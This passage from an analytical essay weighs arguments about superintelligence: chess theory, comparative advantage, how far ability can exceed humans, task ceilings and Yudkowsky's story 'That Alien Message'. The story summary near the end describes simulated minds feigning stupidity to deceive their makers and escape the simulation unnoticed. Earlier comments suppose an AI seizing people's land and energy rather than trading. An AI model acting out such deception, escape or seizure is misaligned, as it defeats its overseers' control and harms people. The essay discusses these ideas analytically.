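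Another reader preferred Zermelo's theorem, which is proved by working backwards from the end of a game. Every final position in chess is a win, a draw or a loss, and each earlier position is labelled with the best result that the player to move can force. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one is a mistake against any opponent, so some moves really are better than others. But there are only three labels, so two moves that both keep a draw get the same one, even if a human opponent would find one of them far harder to answer. The reader conceded that this doesn't fit well with arrows of different lengths.

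A further comment illustrates how much the theorems leave out, using two programs that are perfect by the standard of either theorem because they never make a move that worsens their label. Bot A chooses the safe moves that people find hardest to meet. Bot B offers a draw whenever perfect play would lead to one, and if its opponent refuses, it heads for positions where mistakes are unlikely. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, Bot A would beat almost everyone, while Bot B would draw with anyone who accepted its offer. Bot B could therefore score half a point against both a beginner and the world champion, a pattern that no Elo rating would predict.

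The two bots differ in how well they exploit their opponents' mistakes, and we can't measure that without saying who the opponents are. Tessa's arrows make sense if their length is the change in expected score against, say, typical tournament players. Her explanation is then a good one, but it depends on the stronger player's moves staying better when the opponents change, which we know only from millions of games. She acknowledges this earlier in the conversation when she tells Humman that player comparisons didn't have to be mostly transitive. A superintelligence's success against people would likewise depend less on perfect play than on which mistakes people make.

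### One dimension or many

Outside chess, serious writers make a version of Humman's argument. "Intelligence is not a quantity", according to Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, which is about AI that can do the full range of work that people do. Such a system might be very fast and good at finding patterns, yet fragile in rare cases. People would have different blind spots, so human and machine judgement together would continue to beat either alone. The article cites Go, which is a good example because even a weak player who knew about the ring attack could have helped KataGo by warning it.

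Chess is a worse example for this view. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a human and a program, and for a time people thought such teams would outperform programs alone. The economist Daniel Susskind writes in *What will remain for people to do* that it is no longer clear that the human contributes anything. Stafford gives the highest human rating ever as 2,882 and puts the best engines above 3,600, though engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, so the gap is only a rough guide. A weaker partner helps only if someone can tell when the stronger one is wrong. A human can recognise the ring attack in Go, but a human who objects to a modern chess engine's strange move has usually missed something.

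Minds can sometimes be ranked even if intelligence has many dimensions. If one agent is better than another at every skill, it ranks higher however we weight the skills. If it is better at only most of them, the ranking depends on which skills matter for the task. The definition of superintelligence avoids much of this problem by requiring better performance than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who stress the many dimensions of intelligence can still argue that no such system will appear, because AI will remain brilliant at some things and poor at others.

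The evidence on whether minds can be ranked by ability is mixed. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of about 100 language models on standard tests and found that a single dimension accounted for roughly 80% of the variation. Models that did better at one kind of test tended to do better at the others, as we would expect if training a larger model on more text improves most skills at once. This doesn't show that a model is equally good at every skill, because it could improve at all of them and still be poor at one.

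Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to bring about superintelligence across all domains soon afterwards, contrary to the common expectation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. AI research may be unusually easy to automate because a computer can score many of its experiments within hours, whereas a diplomat may wait years to learn whether a treaty worked. This is a reason to expect uneven progress, but how uneven depends on how much skill carries over between fields, and the test scores suggest that quite a lot does.

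### No-free-lunch theorems

Humman half remembers the no-free-lunch theorems and thinks they prove him right. The theorems state that every method of prediction or search does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

Suppose a world lasts four days, and on each day a lamp is either on or off. There are 16 possible histories. Someone watches for three days and predicts the fourth. Every three-day record continues with "on" in one history and "off" in another, so any rule she uses is right in exactly 8 of the 16, and a careful scientist does no better on average than someone who flips a coin.

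The AI researcher François Chollet used the idea most seriously, in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, because any method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. The theorem does imply this, but two minds in the same world can still differ in ability, because the world doesn't contain all possible problems in equal numbers. In the story, Tessa points out that the charge of an electron has been the same every day so far. Someone who bets that it will be the same tomorrow will win, even though there are as many imaginable worlds in which it changes. Equal weighting would also make Humman no better at chess than a five-year-old.

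The theorem rules out a mind that is best at everything imaginable. The arguments about superintelligence don't require such a mind, because they are about how people and machines compare on problems both would actually face.

### Comparative advantage

Humman also wants to become Assi's partner in team chess, and when Assi declines, he appeals to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. According to this law, two producers can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Tessa explains it with two countries that make sausages and buns:

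| | Labour per sausage | Labour per bun |
|---|---|---|
| Country without machines | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Country with machines | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

Both countries gain if they exchange one bun for one sausage. The country with machines spends 1 minute on a bun and gets a sausage that would have taken it 2 minutes to make. The other country spends 60 minutes on a sausage and gets a bun that would have taken it 120.

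But the richer country saves only 1 minute per sausage. If shipping each sausage takes more than a minute of its work, or if some sausages are rotten and checking each one takes more than a minute, it will do better to make its own. Similarly, explaining a chess question to Humman would take Assi longer than answering it, and Assi would also have to check Humman's answer.

The law of comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so it can't support Humman's main claim. It does support the claim that the less able side can still be useful, which has serious defenders. In his talk *Human life in a post-AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen appeals to the law as a reason to expect more leisure rather than mass unemployment. Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) makes the fullest popular case.

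The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but he points out that it may be more valuable doing something else. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere, which is probably little. So the human keeps the job even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

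This argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks computing power does, but energy doesn't, because people need it too. Being good at pulling things didn't save horses once cars appeared, because stables took up city land that owners could use more profitably. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said it was in effect an argument for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

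Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens if computing power keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as may be true of producing energy. People can't supply ever more of such work, so AI eventually does it too, even where people have the comparative advantage. If replacing a worker takes *C* units of computing power, and each unit adds *A* to output, then in the long run the worker's wage is at most

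$$W = A \times C$$

since an employer who had to pay more would use the computer. The wage stays above zero, as Smith says, but it stops rising with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain and 10<sup>54</sup> for the computers that might eventually exist. Ten billion people would then contribute about one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total, and their share of income would shrink accordingly.

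Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy can pay more for, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both. Susskind is less confident about wages. He points to models in which they fall to zero as the tasks left for people dwindle, and he thinks economic theory doesn't settle which outcome to expect.

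All these arguments assume that people would be free to trade. In *Comparative advantage and AI*, Lermen (2025) argues against the idea that the law of comparative advantage makes advanced AI safe. He was responding to a website by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The site shows ten humans and ten AIs dividing up work. Lermen objects that companies can keep adding AIs, and that a more powerful party may do better by taking what it wants than by trading. As an example, he says that people don't trade with ants. Ricardo's law compares trading with being left alone, so it doesn't apply to the choice between trading and taking.

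A reader answered that this is because ants can't make agreements. If mosquitoes could promise not to bite, it would be cheaper to supply them with stored blood than to exterminate them. Another reader replied that mosquitoes could bargain only because they harm us, and that killing people would take an AI effort only once but gain it their land and energy permanently. Which reader is right depends on what people could offer, how hard it would be to remove them and what the AI wanted.

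### Whether anyone thinks like Mr. Humman

Many readers disliked the story, including some who agreed with its message. One said Humman "reads like a caricature". Another, who follows debates about AI every day, had seen nobody in a position of power deny that some minds are more intelligent than others. They thought smart critics would resent being represented by a fool like Humman.

Other readers said they knew people like him. One described a talented young programmer who answered every worry about superintelligence with remarks like "I'd just pull the plug". Lermen cited Krier's website as proof that experts at leading companies hold similar views. This is weak evidence, because Krier told Lermen he doesn't think comparative advantage alone will make AI go well. Charles Dillon also accuses Lermen, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, of attacking a position nobody held. Dillon himself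 doubts that comparative advantage guarantees enough jobs or adequate pay.

The critics are right about the economists, because Smith, Susskind and Restrepo all discuss a world in which machines are better than people at every task, which Humman says is impossible. These economists could agree with everything Tessa says about ranking and still disagree with Yudkowsky about the danger. The *Arab News* article is closer to Humman's view, but its claim that people and machines have different blind spots was correct about KataGo.

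One reader observed that nobody seems to make Humman's arguments about chess any more, and wondered whether anyone ever had. Another found that Kasparov, then world champion, had said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, eight years before he lost to Deep Blue.

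## How far above the human level ability could go

Chess programs kept improving after they passed Kasparov. How far minds in general could surpass humans depends partly on how much of the possible range of ability humans already cover. Yudkowsky thinks humans cover very little of it.

### From mouse to Einstein

In everyday life people deal only with other people, so they picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Albert Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a longer scale that starts with the mouse, moves up to the chimpanzee, then reaches the village idiot with Einstein right beside him, and continues far beyond Einstein. He argues that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two men was the genius, and that their brains have the same parts and differ at most by small genetic adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both much more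 deeply.

When Yudkowsky showed this drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had known about the idea of a Jupiter-sized computer since he was twelve, and thought that it belonged on the right. He concedes that this is generalising from fiction.

The spacing affects how much warning people would get. Suppose AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone who spaced the points evenly would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, chose these dates as an illustration. He had found the argument convincing, but in 2017 he described a problem with it in *Where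 The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. In one task after another, machines had taken decades to get from the level of a poor human performer to that of the best.

### Why chess took 49 years

Alexander got his data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which later published fuller estimates. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program was rated about 800, the level of a human beginner, although the sources for early ratings are poor. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the human record of 2,851, set by Kasparov. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. By 2020 the best program was rated 3,558.

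Those figures imply a gain of about 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 points a year afterwards. The comparison between people and programs is rough, but progress does not appear to have slowed at the human level. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the best humans are nowhere near the end of the scale, but counts against his view that the human part of it is short.

Other games took decades too. AI Impacts (2020) gives more than 30 years for English draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where programs had reached only a high professional level. Alexander had once cited Go as a fast crossing, because no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol six months later. But Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the whole crossing at more than 30 years, since programs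 were already better than human beginners by 1987 and the sudden jump covered only the top of the range. Programs crossed the range much faster at recognising what is in a photograph. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), they took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

Alexander considers several explanations for the wide range of human ability. Grace's is that harmful mutations keep appearing, so people differ a lot even though their brains share a design. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or is easy to improve. Alexander accepts that mutations could explain why people vary, but he still can't see why the variation should look large beside the gap between a mouse and a person.

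People may differ so much at chess because the brain didn't evolve for it. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and a few may have found a more direct route. If so, people should differ much less at tasks the brain did evolve for, such as judging distances and steering around obstacles. Alexander tested this against self-driving cars, which in 2017 seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. This suggests that people differ widely at driving too, which is a reason to doubt the explanation, at least as a complete one.

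A machine may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range. Alexander agrees that this happens but is surprised that the average falls there so often. One of his readers gave a good answer, which was that people only hold contests that either side could win. Nobody holds contests between people and spreadsheets at adding up columns, for example. Machines crossed the human range in arithmetic almost at once, and a list of tasks where the crossing took a long time leaves such cases out.

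Alexander thinks the best explanation is that the human range really is enormous. On an imagined IQ scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human would then score well above every chimpanzee, but most of the scale would lie within the human range. He looks for support in the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of 3 against 5). Nobody knows which calculation is appropriate, if either is, so the spacing of the points on Yudkowsky's scale depends partly on the choice of units.

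Alexander draws both a comforting and a worrying conclusion from a wide range of human intelligence. AI improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross that range. But if evolution got from apes to Einstein in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once a brain has the right basic design.

Another reader suggested that progress in chess was slow because of how the programs worked. Early ones mostly checked every sequence of moves to a certain depth. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further takes about 30 times as much computing. If computers double in speed every 18 months, each extra move takes more than seven years of progress. Real programs did better than this by skipping most bad moves, but they still needed exponentially more computing for steady gains. If this reader is right, crossing times in chess are a poor guide to systems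 that learn in a different way.

### Crossing the human range since 2022

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, puts people and AI models on one scale by treating each group of people as another test-taker. It uses mainly technical and scientific tests, and leaves out eight that their designers had made easy for people and hard for AI.

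| Group of people | Score | When the leading AI models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled person from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| PhD-level expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

AI models went from average to expert in 29 months, much faster than in chess but much slower than Alexander's one day. The gap between experts and top performers is as large as the gap between average people and experts, which fits Hofstadter's placement of Einstein better than Yudkowsky's. But the figure for top performers depends on two test results, one of them from a single three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that the projected date for mathematics already looks too late, because AI systems were solving important open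 problems by August 2026.

A single score also hides large differences between skills. The same group's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates four of them. By September 2026, the leading models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge. On a test of hazardous biology, the best model scored 88% and human experts about 61%, though the researchers think such tests mostly reward broad recall. On long tasks that a model works through by itself, the models were about level with skilled non-specialists. On abstract visual puzzles, they had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. This is the uneven pattern that Alexander described. The placement of the human groups is uncertain, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test and test-taker.

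Matching experts on a test also does not mean matching them at work. Hundreds of experts helped write GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. According to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied thousands of tasks from real jobs and found that AI had improved smoothly, without sudden surges, which does not rule out fast improvement.

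### What limits a brain

Human brains have physical limits that computers don't have. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and the birth canal limits how large it can be at birth. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Nobody knows how much ability each extra watt adds, so we can't infer from this ratio how much more able the data centre could be.

In 2013, Yudkowsky tried to learn about this from evolution. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, or if larger brains produced little more of it, natural selection should favour the lower energy use, and the brain should shrink. Over millions of years, however, our ancestors' brains became better organised and also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that the benefits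 of extra thinking continued to outweigh the energy it used, and that extra brain tissue continued to produce more thinking.

He admits that this doesn't quantify the gain from a larger brain. Most of the difference between people and chimpanzees probably comes from how the brain works rather than its size. Von Neumann didn't need a brain twice the usual size, and brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so the benefit of size may have levelled off recently. The argument is good evidence against the view that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, but we can infer little from it about a brain a thousand times larger, because evolution never made one.

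Brains are also slow. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in sequence, however many neurons work side by side. Yudkowsky calculates that a computer processor of 2013 could carry out 10<sup>14</sup> steps in a day, one after another. If people had made one remark every five seconds for the past 150,000 years, they would have made only about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. Signals also travel slowly in the brain. At 100 metres a second, fast for a nerve fibre, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre covers about 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could pass messages between its ends as quickly as a brain does.

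Yudkowsky nevertheless expected AI to gain more from better algorithms than from speed. He remarked that the species that dominates the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. Fast thinkers would also have to wait for the results of experiments. Astronomers already use every minute of telescope time, so they would gain little from thinking twice as fast. But many laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time is the scarcer resource there. This inference is rough, since cells can keep growing in a closed laboratory.

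Anyone with the files can also copy a trained program in minutes, whereas each new surgeon has to train for many years. The copies could share memories directly. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who can give each other complete skills instead of having to explain them in words, as people do.

He also gives a serious argument against expecting much from any of this. People went to the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but one human brain couldn't have managed it either. Perhaps most of the human advantage came from language and writing, which let knowledge build up over generations. If so, a species crosses that threshold only once, and an AI could not repeat the gain. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press brought enormous gains long after people could write, so better ways of sharing knowledge can bring large gains more than once. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already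 crossed every important threshold. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining gains would be.

### Whether people can already think any thought

Some people believe that humans have already crossed the only important threshold in intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. If so, a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) has a "General Intelligence Theorem" with much the same content. In the novel's future, human-level minds run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences because no higher kind of thinking exists.

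The idea resembles Turing's 1936 theorem that one simple machine with an endless paper tape can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A person with enough paper can follow the machine's rules, and so can compute anything a computer can.

Yudkowsky objects that computing something is different from understanding it. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, use the paper tape to simulate von Neumann doing linear algebra, but they still wouldn't understand it. Likewise, someone could work out by hand a language model's answer to a question in Chinese without knowing a word of Chinese. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word. At five seconds per operation, a person would need more than 30,000 years to produce the first one.

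Deutsch could reply that he never equated explaining with simulating. But Turing's theorem is only about computation, so he would then need other evidence that people could come to understand everything. Yudkowsky observes that people could seemingly grasp every future technology they can imagine. He doesn't think this is strong evidence, and we would expect it even if some technologies were beyond human understanding, because people couldn't have imagined those.

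Even if Deutsch is right, universality would be of limited use to people in a conflict. They might be able to understand a superintelligence's plan after 30 years of study, but that wouldn't help them if the plan took a week to carry out.

### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that improvements get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but economists estimate that keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

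In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", ability grows only with the logarithm of the work that goes into it. Suppose an AI does a million units of work on improving itself and gains about 13.8 units of ability, the natural logarithm of 1,000,000. If it then adds those 13.8 units to its work, its gain rises to ln(1,000,013.8), an increase of only about 0.00001, so self-improvement would be over after one round.

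Yudkowsky doesn't believe that intelligence works like this, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took for the previous step. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". One difficulty is that natural selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns.

Chess is one of Thorstad's better examples, but how bad the returns look depends on the unit. Computers became at least a hundred times as powerful each decade, while the best programs gained about 400 rating points. A hundredfold increase for a fixed number of points sounds poor. But 400 points means ten times better odds against the same opponent. Measured in odds, performance grew roughly as the square root of computing power, which is still a diminishing return but a much better one than a logarithm. (Programmers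 also improved the software, so the return on hardware alone was lower.)

Thorstad's argument is mainly about how fast AI could improve, and it is weaker as an argument about how far. Chess programs went from beginner level to hundreds of rating points above any human despite diminishing returns, because people kept supplying more computing power and better ideas. Diminishing returns would keep AI close to the human level only if those supplies ran out soon after AI reached that level.

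### Task ceilings

A task ceiling is the best performance that a task allows, however able the agent. In tic-tac-toe, an attentive child can reach it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in many important tasks. They reject the mouse-to-Einstein scale because they think nobody can define intelligence well enough to compare species on it. They prefer to compare power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans today have vastly more power than distant ancestors with almost the same biology because they have better tools and knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool. They think machines outclass people at chess because speed matters so much in the game, and they think few real tasks are similar. They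 predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A standard way of scoring forecasts shows what such a ceiling looks like. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. Suppose that, on all the evidence available, an event has probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The average score is

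$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If *p* is 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.6, their expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The first term comes from the forecaster's error, and nobody can reduce the second. A perfect forecaster's expected score would be 0.21, which is hardly better.

But *p* depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who had seen private polls might correctly put the same event at 95%, and the unavoidable part of the score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. A more able mind might therefore gain little from reasoning better about the same news reports but a lot from finding better evidence.

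In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, agrees that ceilings exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. Later the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who predicted events unusually well, and others then did better still by combining many people's forecasts. The group compares assuming that today's best is the limit to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. This argument is a good reason not to assume the ceiling is exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show that there is much room above it. The group accepts that forecasting may have little room left for improvement.

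AI forecasters have improved quickly since then, which provides a test. In 2023 GPT-4 did no better than someone who always answered 50%, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In 2024 the best models scored 0.122 on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, about the same as the general public's 0.121. Superforecasters did better, with 0.096. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters modestly ahead (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

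Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, in a single round, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, held a separate competition in the summer of 2026 in which people and programs answered the same questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

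Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since nobody has shown that AI is clearly better than trained teams. But we would see the same results if AI were passing through the human level on its way up. Scores that stayed flat for the next few years would be much better evidence of a ceiling.

There is already a hint of a ceiling in forecasting. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench questions that came with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. None of the 527 forecasters, human and machine, reliably did better than the price they were given. But the price already combines what many bettors know, so it may be hard to beat even when everyone is far from the ceiling.

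### Chaos

Physics sets some ceilings exactly. In a chaotic system, such as the pinball table where each bounce multiplied the error by five, small errors grow exponentially. Let *τ* be the time an error takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. If the first measurement is wrong by *δ* and the prediction becomes useless once the error reaches *Δ*, it stays useful for a time

$$T = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

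Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends how far ahead one can predict by *τ* × ln(1,000), or about 6.9*τ*. On the pinball table, that is about four more bounces. Each further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount. Someone whose measurements are a thousand times finer than the error they can tolerate would need measurements a million times finer than that error to predict twice as far ahead.

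Weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superintelligence with far better instruments might extend its forecasts by days, but it couldn't predict whether a particular afternoon next year would be rainy.

The same sensitivity can make a chaotic system easy to steer for someone who can keep measuring and correcting. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small amounts of leftover fuel to send an old spacecraft past the Moon several times and on to a comet, which it reached in 1985. Tiny pushes were enough because the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun magnified their effects.

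### Which ceilings would limit power

Forecasting wars and elections probably has a fairly low ceiling, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this matters for stories in which an AI foresees everything its opponents do. A plan that depends on a long chain of correct predictions about people would probably fail, whoever made it. It is harder to say whether persuasion also has a low ceiling, and the best evidence comes from trials with real people.

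Low ceilings don't always prevent large gains, however. Someone who wins 51% of even bets has about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and about a 98% chance after 10,000. An AI that was only slightly better than people at predicting share prices could become rich this way, at least until other traders noticed and prices adjusted.

In science and engineering, some ceilings are closer than others. The best ordinary solar cells turn more than a quarter of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, and theory allows about a third, so even a superintelligence could not double their output without changing the design. Computer chips use thousands of times more energy than the minimum that physics requires. For drugs, new materials and software, nobody knows where the ceiling is. Discoveries in these fields would also give an AI the kind of power that Narayanan and Kapoor describe,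 since in their account people became powerful through technology.

If a task has a ceiling as low as tic-tac-toe's, both sides can reach it, and any contest between them would have to be decided by something else, such as which side had more money, machines or allies.

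## How much a fast mind could learn from little data

Forecasters may gain more from finding new evidence than from thinking harder about the evidence they have. Yudkowsky thinks people leave most of their evidence unused, at least in physics. He argued this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which people work out the physics of another universe from a handful of pictures.

### One bit a second

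The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every 1.005 seconds, one star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and the changes look evenly spaced only from Earth. People record each change as one bit, brighter or dimmer.

Within two minutes they notice that the bits come in groups of 32, because each group closely resembles the one before. After about four and a half hours the message almost repeats itself, so they arrange the groups in rows of 512 and start to see a picture. When the stars stop, the picture has 256 rows, or

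$$32 \times 512 \times 256 = 4{,}194{,}304 \text{ bits}$$

and has taken just under 49 days to arrive.

After ten years of silence, two theories remain. One is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under fixed rules. People can easily invent a theory that fits bits they have already seen, so they give brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

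Then a second picture arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third picture, ten years later, is the first to contain information about acceleration, and it forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect.

Over the following millennia, people work out that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures aren't very bright. They figure out the creatures' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and eventually escape the simulation without the creatures suspecting anything.

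Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. But the story also depends on new data arriving. A planet of geniuses studied the first picture for ten years and couldn't decide between the two theories until about two minutes of the second picture had arrived.

### How fast the story's minds run

From the creatures' first words to the end takes three of their days, which is half a billion years for the people. The ratio is

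$$\frac{5 \times 10^{8} \text{ years} \times 365 \text{ days per year}}{3 \text{ days}} \approx 6 \times 10^{10}$$

so one alien second lasts about 1,900 human years. Vinge's prisoner, by comparison, thought only a million times faster than the captors. Arthur Frost used a lower speed in his 2024 adaptation of the story, which Yudkowsky reviewed. There a million years pass in about three alien hours, a ratio of roughly 3 × 10<sup>9</sup>.

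AI systems in 2026 are nowhere near either figure. A person speaks two or three words a second. Commercial language models commonly write about a hundred, and the fastest, on special chips, write more than a thousand. At a hundred times human speed, a model would do 300 days of thinking in three days, and at a thousand times, about eight years of it.

Copies can make up some of the difference. A crew of nine people runs the story's Earth for most of the half a billion years, so the effort takes about 4.5 billion person-years. Roughly five billion copies, each working at a hundred times human speed, could do that much work in three days. They couldn't replace half a billion years of sequential work, though, because copies working in parallel can't build on results that none of them has reached yet.

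Better chips wouldn't be enough either. If a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, a mind 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> times as fast must perform 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> sequential steps a second. That is over a thousand times the clock speed of a modern processor, and light travels only a twentieth of a millimetre during each step. In the story, the simulation avoids this problem because it runs in a universe whose physics allows far better computers than ours.

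A reader of Frost's version thought speed was the smaller part of the problem. The people in the story have a whole universe to compute with and can do experiments in it, whereas a real AI has only the machines that people give it. Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor, but still thought it gave a reasonable feeling for why a very superhuman AI with the wrong aims would be dangerous. A thousandfold advantage would be enough to preserve some of that feeling, since such a mind would have about a year to think between breakfast and dinner, though not geological ages.

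### What one bit can teach

Yudkowsky agrees with people who tell him that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data, but he objects to their assumption that the limit must be near what a clever human can deduce.

Suppose someone has many hypotheses, and each of them predicts the next bit with certainty. Hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. If a 1 arrives, it eliminates the second group, with probability 1 − *p*. If a 0 arrives, it eliminates the first group, with probability *p*. The average amount eliminated is therefore

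$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than a half, and reaches a half only if *p* is 0.5. A single bit can do much better than that by luck. If *p* is 0.99 and a 0 arrives, 99% of the probability disappears at once, but this happens only one time in a hundred, and the average for such a bit is about 2%.

Twenty evenly balanced bits, each halving the number of remaining hypotheses, are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million. The first four pictures in the story contain nearly 17 million bits, though most of these are not evenly balanced, because neighbouring groups resemble each other. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a redundant message can't convey more than its compressed version would. A bit also carries no information about a quantity it has no correlation with.

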